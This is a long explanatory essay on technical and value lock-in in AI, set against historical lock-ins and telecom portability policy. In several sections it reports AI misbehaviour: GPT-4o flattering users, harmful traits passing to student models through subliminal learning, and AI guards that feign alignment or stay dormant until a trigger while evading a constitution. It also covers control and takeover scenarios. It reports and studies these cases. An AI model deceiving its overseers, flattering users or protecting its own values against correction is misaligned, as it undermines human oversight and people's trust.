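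Some accounts describe people gradually handing control to AI, with nobody stopping them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues that these accounts include the feedback that speeds up the process but leave out the feedback that slows it, such as political resistance. This is a fair objection to treating delegation as inevitable, but it is not evidence that resistance would come in time. In the case of leaded petrol, it took decades.

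### Fast turnover above a fixed design

AI companies can replace their models every few months while keeping much the same underlying design, much as London rebuilt thousands of houses after the Great Fire but kept most of its streets. Replacing the models may even entrench that design, because each new transformer adds to what engineers know about transformers. Similarly, each new set of railway wheels was made to fit the existing track.

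The table compares each layer with the historical case it most resembles.

| Layer | Closest case | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Models | houses on fixed plots | a company can replace a model everywhere at once |
| Architecture | light-water reactors | researchers can test small versions cheaply and mix designs |
| CUDA | the QWERTY keyboard | a few large buyers can afford to switch alone |
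| Power plants | coal plants | the AI they supply does not depend on the fuel |
| Skill in checking | COBOL expertise | people can keep practising |

AI differs most from a street plan in how much coordination a change requires. Moving a street required the agreement of many owners, but an AI company can change its models' architecture on its own. Its users send and receive text as before, and the company often trains its next model from scratch anyway. If a better design runs well on existing chips, one company's success with it should be enough to make others follow. In this respect AI is much less prone to lock-in than a railway gauge or a grid frequency.

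A better design that needed different chips would be much harder to establish. Chip makers would want customers first, researchers would want chips and software, and companies would want results from large models before they paid for either. Matrix multiplication is therefore a better candidate for lasting lock-in than the transformer. The loss from that lock-in might be large or zero, since nobody has yet built an alternative at a scale that would show what it could do.

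## How values embedded in AI systems could persist

An AI company can replace a model within weeks, but the new model may have much the same values as the old one if the company trains it the same way. If the same values pass through enough generations of models, and people come to share them, the result could be value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes dominant and very hard for later people to change.

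### Where a model's values come from

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of human writing. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the model absorbs human values along with knowledge in the process, although nobody programs those values in.

Developers then adjust these values using human ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites research by Santurkar and colleagues showing that models trained this way moved towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people, and represented older and religious people less well. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) adds that raters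 tend to reward agreement more than correction, which teaches models to flatter.

Companies also write principles for their models. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and a model also does much of the rating of answers.

### How a new model inherits them

A company that retires a model still has the ratings and guidelines it used to train that model. Reusing them is cheaper than producing new ones. But old ratings record what people preferred when they gave them, so a new model trained on them can learn preferences that people no longer have.

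Values can also pass from one company's models to another's. In 2023, researchers at Stanford trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Developers can also train on another model's text by accident, because so much of it is on the web. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training data contained ChatGPT's answers. A model could learn moral judgements in the same way.

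Written principles are even easier to copy. For its first published constitution, in 2023, Anthropic borrowed from Apple's terms of service and from rules DeepMind had written for its chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released their principles for anyone to reuse. Models may also influence these principles, since Anthropic asked earlier versions of its model, Claude, for comments on the constitution it published in January 2026.

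### Traits hidden in numbers

Developers who train one model on another's answers can remove answers they dislike, but the new model may still pick up the old one's traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After discarding anything that was not a number, they trained a "student" model on the lists. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports that the student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before. A teacher that gave harmful answers also passed on this tendency, and one student recommended murdering a husband in his sleep.

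The effect usually requires the teacher and the student to start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved that in this case a small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledged when *Nature* published the work in April 2026 that the traits were simple and that it is unclear how the data carry them.

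Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a method that reduces computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. With a medium-sized add-on, a student model whose teacher favored wolves named them in about 50 percent of answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training. Without those instructions, it named wolves in 13 percent of answers, not far above the original model's 9 percent. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning for customers works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the results for its models depend on LoRA.

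Students can also pick up a trait different from their teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher told to love emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 tests, an answer other than the teacher's gained the most. The study used LoRA throughout and tested only open models, so its results may have the same weakness as the earlier ones.

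Hidden transmission looks like a minor route between companies, because they usually have different base models. It matters more within a company that builds successive versions on one base model. Ordinary copying is probably more important, because a student model can learn a value directly from answers that express it, without a hidden signal.

### People and AI as each other's evidence

Users can carry values from one model to the next if they adopt a model's opinions and developers then learn from those users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. An AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, and everyone makes a new, imperfect measurement in each round. The people do not talk to each other, but each tells the AI what they believe, and the AI broadcasts its own belief to all of them.

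Each participant combines beliefs according to how confident they are:

user's confidence = own evidence + λ₂ × AI's confidence

AI's confidence = own evidence + λ₁ × total confidence of the users

Here λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 means accepting the other's confidence without adjustment. The confidence on the right side of each equation comes from the previous round.

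The AI and its users mistakenly treat what they hear from each other as independent evidence, when it already reflects what they said earlier. If every user holds one unit of confidence, this becomes (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units two rounds later, where N is the number of users and λ₁ and λ₂ are how much each side trusts the other. If this number is greater than 1, the group locks in to a false belief. With 100 users and equal trust on both sides, that happens when trust exceeds about 0.1.

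| Trust on both sides, 100 users | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of confidence after one round trip | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1 | 1.21 | 4 |
| After ten round trips | 0.000001 | 0.12 | 1 | 6.7 | 1 million |

Above the threshold, recycled evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add to confidence at a steady rate. Early measurements then outweigh all later ones, and the group stops learning. Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times with the product at 1.1, and every run settled on a wrong value. With the product at 0.9, the runs approached the true value.

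In this theorem, however, a belief counts as "false" unless it is exactly right. The equations imply that 100 users with trust of 0.2 would typically be off by less than a tenth of the usual error in a single measurement, because the AI has pooled so many measurements. The group would be far too confident but nearly correct. The error would be much larger if the users shared a misconception, which pooling cannot remove. The model also assumes that a true answer exists, which may not be the case for values.

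The threshold falls as the number of users grows, and would be 0.001 with a million users. Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually trust each source less in a larger group, so having many users does not guarantee lock-in.

Their most questionable assumption is that nobody accounts for the AI's dependence on its users. Many people know that chatbots learn from human writing and tend to agree with whoever is asking. But a user who discounted their own influence on the AI would remove only about a hundredth of the echo, because the rest comes back through the other 99 people. The developer could eliminate the loop, at any level of trust, if it could train only on what users had observed for themselves and exclude what they had learned from the AI. Separating the two is much harder in real conversations than in an equation.

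### A simulation and a year of conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language, using GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people and an authority those people consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority summarised everyone's beliefs and the simulated people updated their own.

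On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. For example, opinions on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg started in two groups and ended at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 200 rounds. This shows that the loop can produce agreement, but the test's design made agreement likely. The same model played every part, the simulated people were told to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence about the world.

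The researchers drew evidence from real users from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a free website over about a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree, and focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

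If the hypothesis is right, diversity should fall over time, and faster once the website switches to a model version trained on newer human data.

| Test, using the main measure | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in diversity over the year | fell | rose |
| Trend after a new version arrived | turned down | turned down both times |

The rise among GPT-3.5 users is evidence against a general narrowing. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to use the models for more things. The result for the last GPT-3.5 update also depended on the measure used, and one alternative measure pointed towards more diversity. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

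A new version also differs from the old one in ways unrelated to its training data, and may attract different questions. The researchers call their evidence early-stage and say they do not know why diversity dropped. People's messages to a chatbot are also a poor guide to their beliefs, since someone who asks only for help with tax may still have unusual opinions about religion.

### Assistants that hold people to their old values

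A personal assistant could preserve values without making everyone alike. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, modelled a user whose assistant learns the user's values and pulls the user back towards them. Meanwhile the social norms that suit the times keep changing. If they change at a steady speed v, the user ends up behind by

lag = (v ÷ w) × (1 + a ÷ m),

where w is how quickly the user learns from the world, a is how strongly the assistant pulls, and m is how quickly it updates its picture of the user. The table uses their standard values of 0.002 for v and 0.05 for w.

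| Assistant's pull (a) | none | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's updating speed (m) | – | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| User's lag behind current norms | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The user has little reason to notice the lag. The distance between the user's values and the assistant's estimate of them is v ÷ m, or 0.02 in the two middle cases, however strongly the assistant influences the user. At that distance, users in this model rely on the assistant 99.8 percent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because the user and the assistant agree while both fall behind. If institutions follow public opinion, the norms also change more slowly.

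In the basic model, the result described as value lock-in is a delay. If norms stop changing, the user and the assistant both eventually catch up, although a strong pull can make this very slow after a sudden shock.

They propose an assistant that pulls less and updates faster when its user has fallen behind. This would require a way to tell which new norms deserve to be followed. Their model counts every change as an improvement, and they acknowledge that this would include the erosion of human rights. Kazeev and Phan propose nearly the opposite, a fixed minimum standard of accuracy, honesty and respect for the law for every model, whatever local users prefer. Such a standard would be a deliberate lock-in, like Unicode's promise never to move a character. It could protect people from harmful changes, but it could also preserve a mistake. For example, respect for American law in the 1850s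 would have included helping to catch people who had escaped from slavery. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem.

### Does AI narrow writing and opinion?

The experimental evidence that AI narrows writing is clearer than the evidence that it narrows opinion. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about cultural topics, some with suggestions from an AI. The suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. When participants wrote about a favourite food or holiday, for instance, the AI tended to suggest pizza or Christmas.

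Switching to another company's model may not help users escape embedded values much. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". The models may have learned from similar text or from each other's output, but the experiment does not show which.

But narrowing also depends on how people use AI. An experiment published in 2024 found that writers who received plot ideas from an AI produced more similar stories. Wan and Kalman (2025) repeated the experiment with ideas from ten AI "personas" with different backgrounds and tastes, and the resulting stories were as varied as stories people wrote without help.

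AI can influence opinions, but it does not always entrench them. Tomašev and colleagues cite one experiment in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which short conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent for at least two months. No study has yet followed people and successive models long enough to see whether their values converge.

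### Revising the written principles

The companies have so far revised their principles often. In May 2024, OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The table lists the main changes up to the end of 2025.

| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | more openness to discussing controversial topics |
| September 2025 | rules for AI agents that act on a user's behalf |
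| October 2025 | more guidance on mental health and emotional reliance |
| December 2025 | principles for users under 18 |

Anthropic replaced its 2023 list of short principles with a long document that explains its reasons and relies more on the model's judgement. The new constitution warns that parts of it will probably look mistaken later. This revision is good evidence that written values are not yet locked in. But a company can change a document without changing how its models behave, and the document leaves out any values that nobody intended the models to have.

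### GPT-4o's flattery and retirement

GPT-4o illustrates that gap. By April 2025 OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users, but an update that month made GPT-4o praise even foolish plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The company later explained that it had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had found the new version slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test scores and early users' reactions were good.

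Removing the model was harder. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested that they had lost a companion or a familiar way of working, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when by the company's count only 0.1 percent of users chose it each day. The protests accounted for about six of the model's 21 months in ChatGPT.

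Switching was technically easy both times because one company controlled every copy. In the second case, the burden of switching fell on users, who had adapted to the model much as typists had adapted to QWERTY. The six-month delay was very short compared with the historical cases, but OpenAI had a replacement ready and only a small minority objected.

### Who can revise, and what they would notice

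The company that develops a closed model decides what values to give it, but governments can put pressure on the company. China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, and a 2025 American executive order required federal agencies to buy only models that meet its definition of ideological neutrality. Anyone with the power to correct a model's values can therefore also use it to impose values. The public has had much less influence. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution for an AI model, and Anthropic later added one principle from that draft, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

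Anyone can retrain their own copy of an open-weight model, which makes it harder for one company to impose its values on everyone. But a fault in a widely used model is also harder to correct, because the copies can't all be recalled. Correction would be harder still if a future system deliberately protected its own values.

People also have to notice that something needs revising. Users recognised GPT-4o's flattery because they could compare the model with the previous week's version. They would have had more trouble noticing a trait that every earlier model shared, or one that developed over twenty years. Ratings may not reveal such a trait if the raters have come to like it.

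Detecting slow changes requires a record from before they began. In the 1960s Clair Patterson's team measured lead in old layers of Greenland's ice to find out how much the air had contained before industry. Writing and opinion surveys from before 2022 could provide a similar baseline for the influence of chatbots. Comparing them with later ones would show how people's values had changed, but not how much of the change AI had caused or whether it was for the worse.

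## Whether advanced AI could make lock-in permanent

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it controlled every copy and wanted to. A set of values would be much harder to remove if the people in control wanted to keep it and had AI systems guarding it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to keep chosen values in force for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, but not AI that is more intelligent than people.

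They claim only that this would be feasible if powerful groups invested in it, not that anyone will. They think it could be a catastrophe or a lasting protection for basic rights, depending on which values were locked in. Their argument has three premises: an institution could store values without loss, AGI systems could pursue those values faithfully, and an institution run by such systems could defend itself.

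### Storing values

Writing preserves values poorly. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a new technology, because they did not record enough of their views. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind and ask it such questions. The mind might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI that had discussed borderline cases at length with the institution's founders.

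Such a mind is data, so copying protects it. For example, if damage changes a given bit in 1 percent of copies each year, a computer can compare the copies every year and restore the majority version.

| Number of copies | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that the majority is wrong | 1 in 100 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 82 million |

Each extra pair of copies makes an error about 30 times rarer, so storing data for much longer takes only a few more copies. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor that hit a building would destroy every copy in it, so the institution would have to spread copies around the world.

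This is the strongest of the premises, but intact data can still lose its meaning. The American government's old programs, for example, have survived repeated moves to new hardware, but nobody can list the rules they contain. A stored mind could explain itself, but it would first have to learn how the world had changed since it was made.

### Keeping AI systems loyal

Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system exactly the goals its makers intend, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem because, with no competitors, it could use a slow, inefficient design and spend years examining the system.

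A system that starts out loyal may still change. It has to keep learning in order to act competently, and learning can alter its values, as it does in people. Error correction cannot prevent this, because the system is processing new information correctly. They suggest that the institution could keep an untouched copy of the original AI as a judge and proceed as follows:

1. When a hard case arises, start several fresh copies of the judge and describe the case to each in a different way.
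2. Have the copies compare their conclusions, and treat disagreement as a warning.
3. Make the working systems follow the ruling, with less experienced copies supervising them.
4. Return the working systems to a tested state as often as their jobs allow.
5. If an argument keeps changing the judges' minds, stop exposing them to it.

In the extreme, the last step means halting philosophy or technology. The institution would then keep its values stable by preventing anything new from testing them. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift, but they are less sure of this premise than of the others. The methods they propose are plausible, but nobody has tried them over even a few decades.

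### Defending the institution

The remaining premise concerns an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. Loyal AI systems would produce its energy and command its forces, so a strike could not cut off its energy and its soldiers would not desert.

An institution with advanced AI could also watch everyone. In 2022, renting eight Nvidia chips with perhaps the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that rate, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching 8 billion people about $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Two decades at the slowest of those rates would reduce the annual cost to about $19 trillion, and two at the fastest to about $8 billion. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance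 would be necessary, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building very destructive weapons or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

Natural disasters matter more over such long periods. One estimate puts the chance that a natural disaster will wipe out humanity or permanently end civilisation at 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. An AI institution should do better, because it would not catch diseases and could use nuclear power if dust blocked the sun.

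They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stopping all change. Lasting trillions of years would require leaving Earth before the sun destroyed it, and possibly surviving contact with aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, and they say the idea deserves a probability of at least 20 percent. These are judgements about what people could do with AGI, not forecasts that a lock-in will happen.

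### Why past regimes ended

No regime has lasted anywhere near that long. Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons and explain how each might disappear.

| Source of instability | Example | Why it might disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | a world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | new leaders changed communism in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and copies can replace lost ones |
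| Technological and social change | printing helped Protestantism spread | inventions would run out, or the institution's lead would be too large for them to matter |
| Internal rebellion | soldiers join a coup or allow it | loyal AI systems would replace the soldiers |

AGI alone does not prevent foreign intervention. Preventing it depends on a world government, or something close to one, which they say people could create, though they do not predict that this will happen. Removing only one source of instability may also achieve little. An analysis they cite suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

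Outside pressure, new technology, ageing and rebellion explain the fall of governments better than the end of technical lock-ins. Rebellion ended none of the lock-ins considered here. Outside pressure did matter to the Southern railways and Ontario's grid, which joined larger neighbouring networks without being conquered. New technology helped to end leaded petrol but did not displace QWERTY or the portage towns. Ageing equipment made it cheaper to abandon coal, but COBOL has become harder to replace as its programmers age.

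Most of these lock-ins ended because someone with authority decided to end them. Britain's government nationalised the railways and mines, Sweden's parliament overruled its voters, and a cartel set the date for the Southern railways to switch. Finnveden and colleagues' list of four causes omits this one, though they do not present the list as complete. An AI-based institution would remove this cause only if the people in charge never wanted to change course or had made it impossible for themselves to do so.

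### MacAskill's broader concept

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, avoids relying on the word "lock-in" because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. MacAskill also worries about rulers who could change society but never do. He therefore looks for effects that could easily have turned out differently, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change greatly afterwards, but which country had won could still matter.

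Some of his mechanisms would give people more control over the future. People could live indefinitely, choose the values of the beings they create, alter their own minds so that they never doubt a religion or political party, or have AI enforce a constitution. Other mechanisms would reduce disruption, such as defence-dominance, in which territory is much easier to defend than to attack. If this were true of star systems, the first groups to settle them could keep them forever.

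People in such a society might not want to leave, because its rulers could have designed them to approve of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the opposite case, in which AI could keep enforcing an agreement after both sides had come to regret it. Unlike users of an old technical standard, who could abandon it by switching together, the parties could not end such an agreement even if they all wanted to.

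MacAskill thinks rulers could make their power permanent in steps. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods, each twice as long as the last, would total 1.3 million years. The government's chance of surviving them all depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per period, the chance would be 17 percent. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved each period, the chance would be 81 percent.

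MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with equal odds. The expected variance would fall by a third if events this century were certain to shift the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction, or if they had a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise left the odds unchanged. The estimate is therefore not a probability of permanent lock-in. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He offers the figure as his own view and does not show a calculation.

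Much depends on how soon AI causes an explosion of technological progress. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a chance of over 1 in 3 that this will start within ten years.

### Competition and changing values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks immortality would not guarantee stable values or control of the world. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software does not die either, but it "consistently rots".

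Firms and nations change partly because new people replace old ones and competitors put pressure on them. Under the AGI argument, neither would happen. The comparison with software is a bigger problem for the argument. Programs usually go wrong because the machines and rules around them change, and a stored judge would have the same problem in a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues' last resort is to stop the world from changing, but only an institution that already controlled the world could do that.

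Hanson doubts that anyone will gain that much control. He thinks only a single AI rapidly outgrowing everyone else would come close, and he considers this unlikely. Finnveden and colleagues instead suppose that most of the world's major powers agree to set up the institution. This answers Hanson on whether lock-in is possible but not on whether it is likely, since countries have struggled to agree on far smaller things.

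Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history, but later called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"* (Karnofsky, 2021). He expects that technology could remove most sources of change, but perhaps not competition between societies. Competition might still end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained a lead equivalent to several centuries, if the major powers divided up space by treaty, or if settlements proved easy to defend.

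Continued competition would not necessarily prevent lock-in. Karnofsky suggests that it might fill the galaxy with whichever beings worked hardest and fought most aggressively, a predictable outcome that nobody would have chosen. Hanson also thinks competition might eventually settle on the "fittest" values, though more slowly than a central power would. In a later post, though, he says civilisations may fall and rise indefinitely unless people find new ways to make cultures adapt.

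Lock-in might become more likely over time, as Karnofsky observes, because an open society can always choose it later, while a locked-in society cannot go back. If the chance of entering a permanent state stayed at 0.1 percent per century, the cumulative chance would reach 63 percent over 100,000 years. A society could try to lower the chance per century by creating institutions to prevent lock-in, but those institutions would themselves have to be long-lasting and powerful. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to protect the long period of moral reflection that MacAskill wants could freeze values instead.

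### Whether the guards would obey

Other critics doubt that AI guards would stay loyal. *Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that advanced systems forced to accept a written constitution would pretend to share its values while looking for ways around it. If so, the guards would be disloyal from the start. The prediction relies on AI valuing its own autonomy much as people do, which is far from certain. But pretence would be hard to rule out. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could behave well until it received a signal its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. They propose inspecting the AI's internal workings as well as its behaviour, but concede that future systems might be hard to interpret.

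The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument as a claim that such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, and nobody has achieved anything similar. Yampolskiy is discussing human safety, but a regime would have the same problem controlling its AI guards. It would not need software with no bugs, since an institution could survive many faults if its other systems caught them. But to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, it would need to keep the yearly risk of a fatal failure below about 1 in 1.4 million.

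If a regime lost control of the AI systems that keep it in power, its people would not necessarily be freed. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people fail to solve alignment, AI systems with unintended goals will probably end up ruling the world. A common reason for expecting this is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would seek power as a means of achieving them. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the thesis's leading defences establishes a version strong enough to support fears of an AI takeover. This weakens the case for expecting an accidental takeover, but it has less bearing on a regime that deliberately instructs its AI systems to keep it in power.

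### Inertia and enforcement

Nobody enforces QWERTY or tries to stop typists from learning Dvorak. Someone who can set a date for the switch or pay for it can often end this kind of lock-in. In an AI-enforced lock-in, the institution best able to coordinate a switch would be the one preventing it, and it could also look for alternatives and suppress them early.

Some technical lock-ins had defenders, such as the makers of leaded petrol and the owners of Britain's coal wagons. They delayed change for decades but eventually lost because governments had power over them, whereas a dominant world institution would have no higher authority to overrule it.

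Religious and political persecution is a closer precedent. MacAskill recalls that in sixteenth-century England Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and that Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209–1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. These cases show that rulers often try to entrench their beliefs, and that destroying an alternative can have more lasting effects than imposing a replacement. We cannot infer from them what would happen if rulers never died and their enforcers never changed sides.

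History is also a poor guide to the time spans. French towns have stayed on Roman sites for about 2,000 years, which is 0.2 percent of a million years. The argument for permanence is that AI could remove the reasons past regimes fell. This is almost the opposite of the usual argument from precedent, that choices about AI may last because old choices have, so a long-lived keyboard layout or railway gauge is hardly evidence for it. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Constant change in the past therefore does not guarantee constant change in the future, but whether society will settle depends on whether untested claims about AI are true and on how people use it.

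The older cases are more useful for understanding which values an enforcer might preserve. Some of its founders' values might have become common through feedback between people and AI, without anyone choosing them. Similarly, the Southern railways planned their switch in detail but moved to a gauge that other railways had inherited.

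## Interoperability, portability and open standards as policy

Governments often ended the older lock-ins late, by banning a product or setting a date for everyone to switch. They can also act earlier and help users switch individually. Portability makes leaving easier by letting users take their data, phone number or settings to another supplier. Interoperability lets systems from different suppliers work together, so users of a small network get the benefits of a large one. An open standard is a published set of rules that anyone may use, which keeps a single owner from controlling the interface between systems.

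Suppose a user can reach 1,000 people on an old messaging service and 50 others on a new one. They value the old service at 10 and the new one at 13, plus 0.01 on either service for each person they can reach. Switching reduces the value of the new service by 5, or by 1 if they can take their contacts and old messages along.

| | Stay | Leave without portability | Leave with portability |
|---|---|---|---|
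| Services not connected | 20 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| Services connected | 20.5 | 18.5 | 22.5 |

With these figures, the user leaves only if the services are connected and the move is cheap. An open standard doesn't change the figures today, but it affects whether they last. If the old service owns the interface, it can start charging for the connection or cut it off once the new service depends on it.

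### Keeping a telephone number

Before May 1993, an American business that changed the telephone company providing its toll-free 800 number had to give up the number, because the three digits after 800 identified the company. Businesses had printed these numbers on stationery, advertisements and cards. From 1 May 1993, a new switching system let them keep their numbers when they changed companies.

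In theory, portability could either raise or lower prices. A company can charge captive customers more, but it also has a reason to offer low prices to new customers who will later be captive. Portability weakens both incentives, so prices could rise in a fast-growing market with many new customers. Toll-free calling grew almost ninefold between 1985 and 1999.

*Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* (Viard, 2007) examines 219 contracts that AT&T offered to large businesses between 1990 and 1994. Some included toll-free calls. The rest served as a control group because they covered only services that customers had always been able to move to another carrier without changing a number. After toll-free numbers became portable in May 1993, prices fell on the contracts with toll-free calls, and fell further where those calls made up more of the contract. Prices in the control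 group did not change significantly. Price lists from AT&T and its rival MCI showed a similar pattern.

Viard estimates that portability cut the price of toll-free calls by about 14 percent for the average customer. Contracts issued after the government announced the change but before it took effect already included part of the cut. The control group makes this unusually good evidence that a switching cost had kept prices up. It is weaker evidence about whether society gained, since a lower price is partly a transfer from AT&T to its customers.

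The result seems to extend beyond toll-free numbers. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Shah and Zhu, 2025) found that average mobile prices also fell significantly after Americans gained the right in 2003 to keep their mobile numbers when they switched companies, and that larger companies cut their prices more. But a telephone number is easy to move because it does the same job at every company, and few of the things that tie people to software are as simple.

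### Opening the telephone network

AT&T had long forbidden customers to attach equipment it had not supplied. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold the Carterfone, which connected a two-way radio to a telephone. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in his favour. According to the online History of Computer Communications, customers could now connect devices that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

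AT&T complied but kept some control. From January 1969 customers could connect other companies' equipment, but only through a protective device that AT&T supplied. History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1969* describes how dozens of start-ups began selling modems, which let computers communicate over telephone lines, and then spent years trying to end this requirement. In 1975 the FCC adopted rules that let customers plug in equipment directly if the manufacturer had registered it as meeting technical limits.

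The best evidence that Carterfone had an effect is that new suppliers appeared. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1982) quoted the state regulator's 1976 finding that many companies besides telephone companies were supplying equipment as a result of Carterfone. The IT Law Wiki quotes Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, who credited competition with lower prices and noted that sales of cordless phones rose from about 4 million in 1985 to 9 million in 1992. The sales figures are weak evidence, because electronics were getting cheaper anyway and the government had broken up AT&T in 1984. Unlike Viard's study, they have no control group.

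AT&T reasonably worried that faulty equipment could harm the network, but that did not mean AT&T had to supply the safeguard. The 1975 rules set limits on things like the strength of a device's signal and left most of the design to the manufacturer. Manufacturers could then introduce answering machines and faster modems without a new ruling for each. Some economists later opposed similar rules for mobile networks, arguing that requiring every network to accept any handset would make networks more alike and give companies less reason to build new ones.

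### Messages, cloud services and chargers in Europe

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to open parts of their services to competitors. Meta has to let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp and Messenger if they ask. In November 2025, more than two years after the EU designated Meta a gatekeeper, the company announced WhatsApp's first two partners, BirdyChat and Haiket. Both were small newcomers, and WhatsApp's users had to opt in to receive messages from people on those services.

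The rule gives small networks a right to connect to WhatsApp but no incentive to do so, and use of that right appears to be very low. Signal and Threema, rivals known for privacy, declined to connect because they did not want to rely on Meta's handling of their users' data. Most Europeans can also install several messaging apps for free, so they can reach their friends on WhatsApp without leaving the app they prefer.

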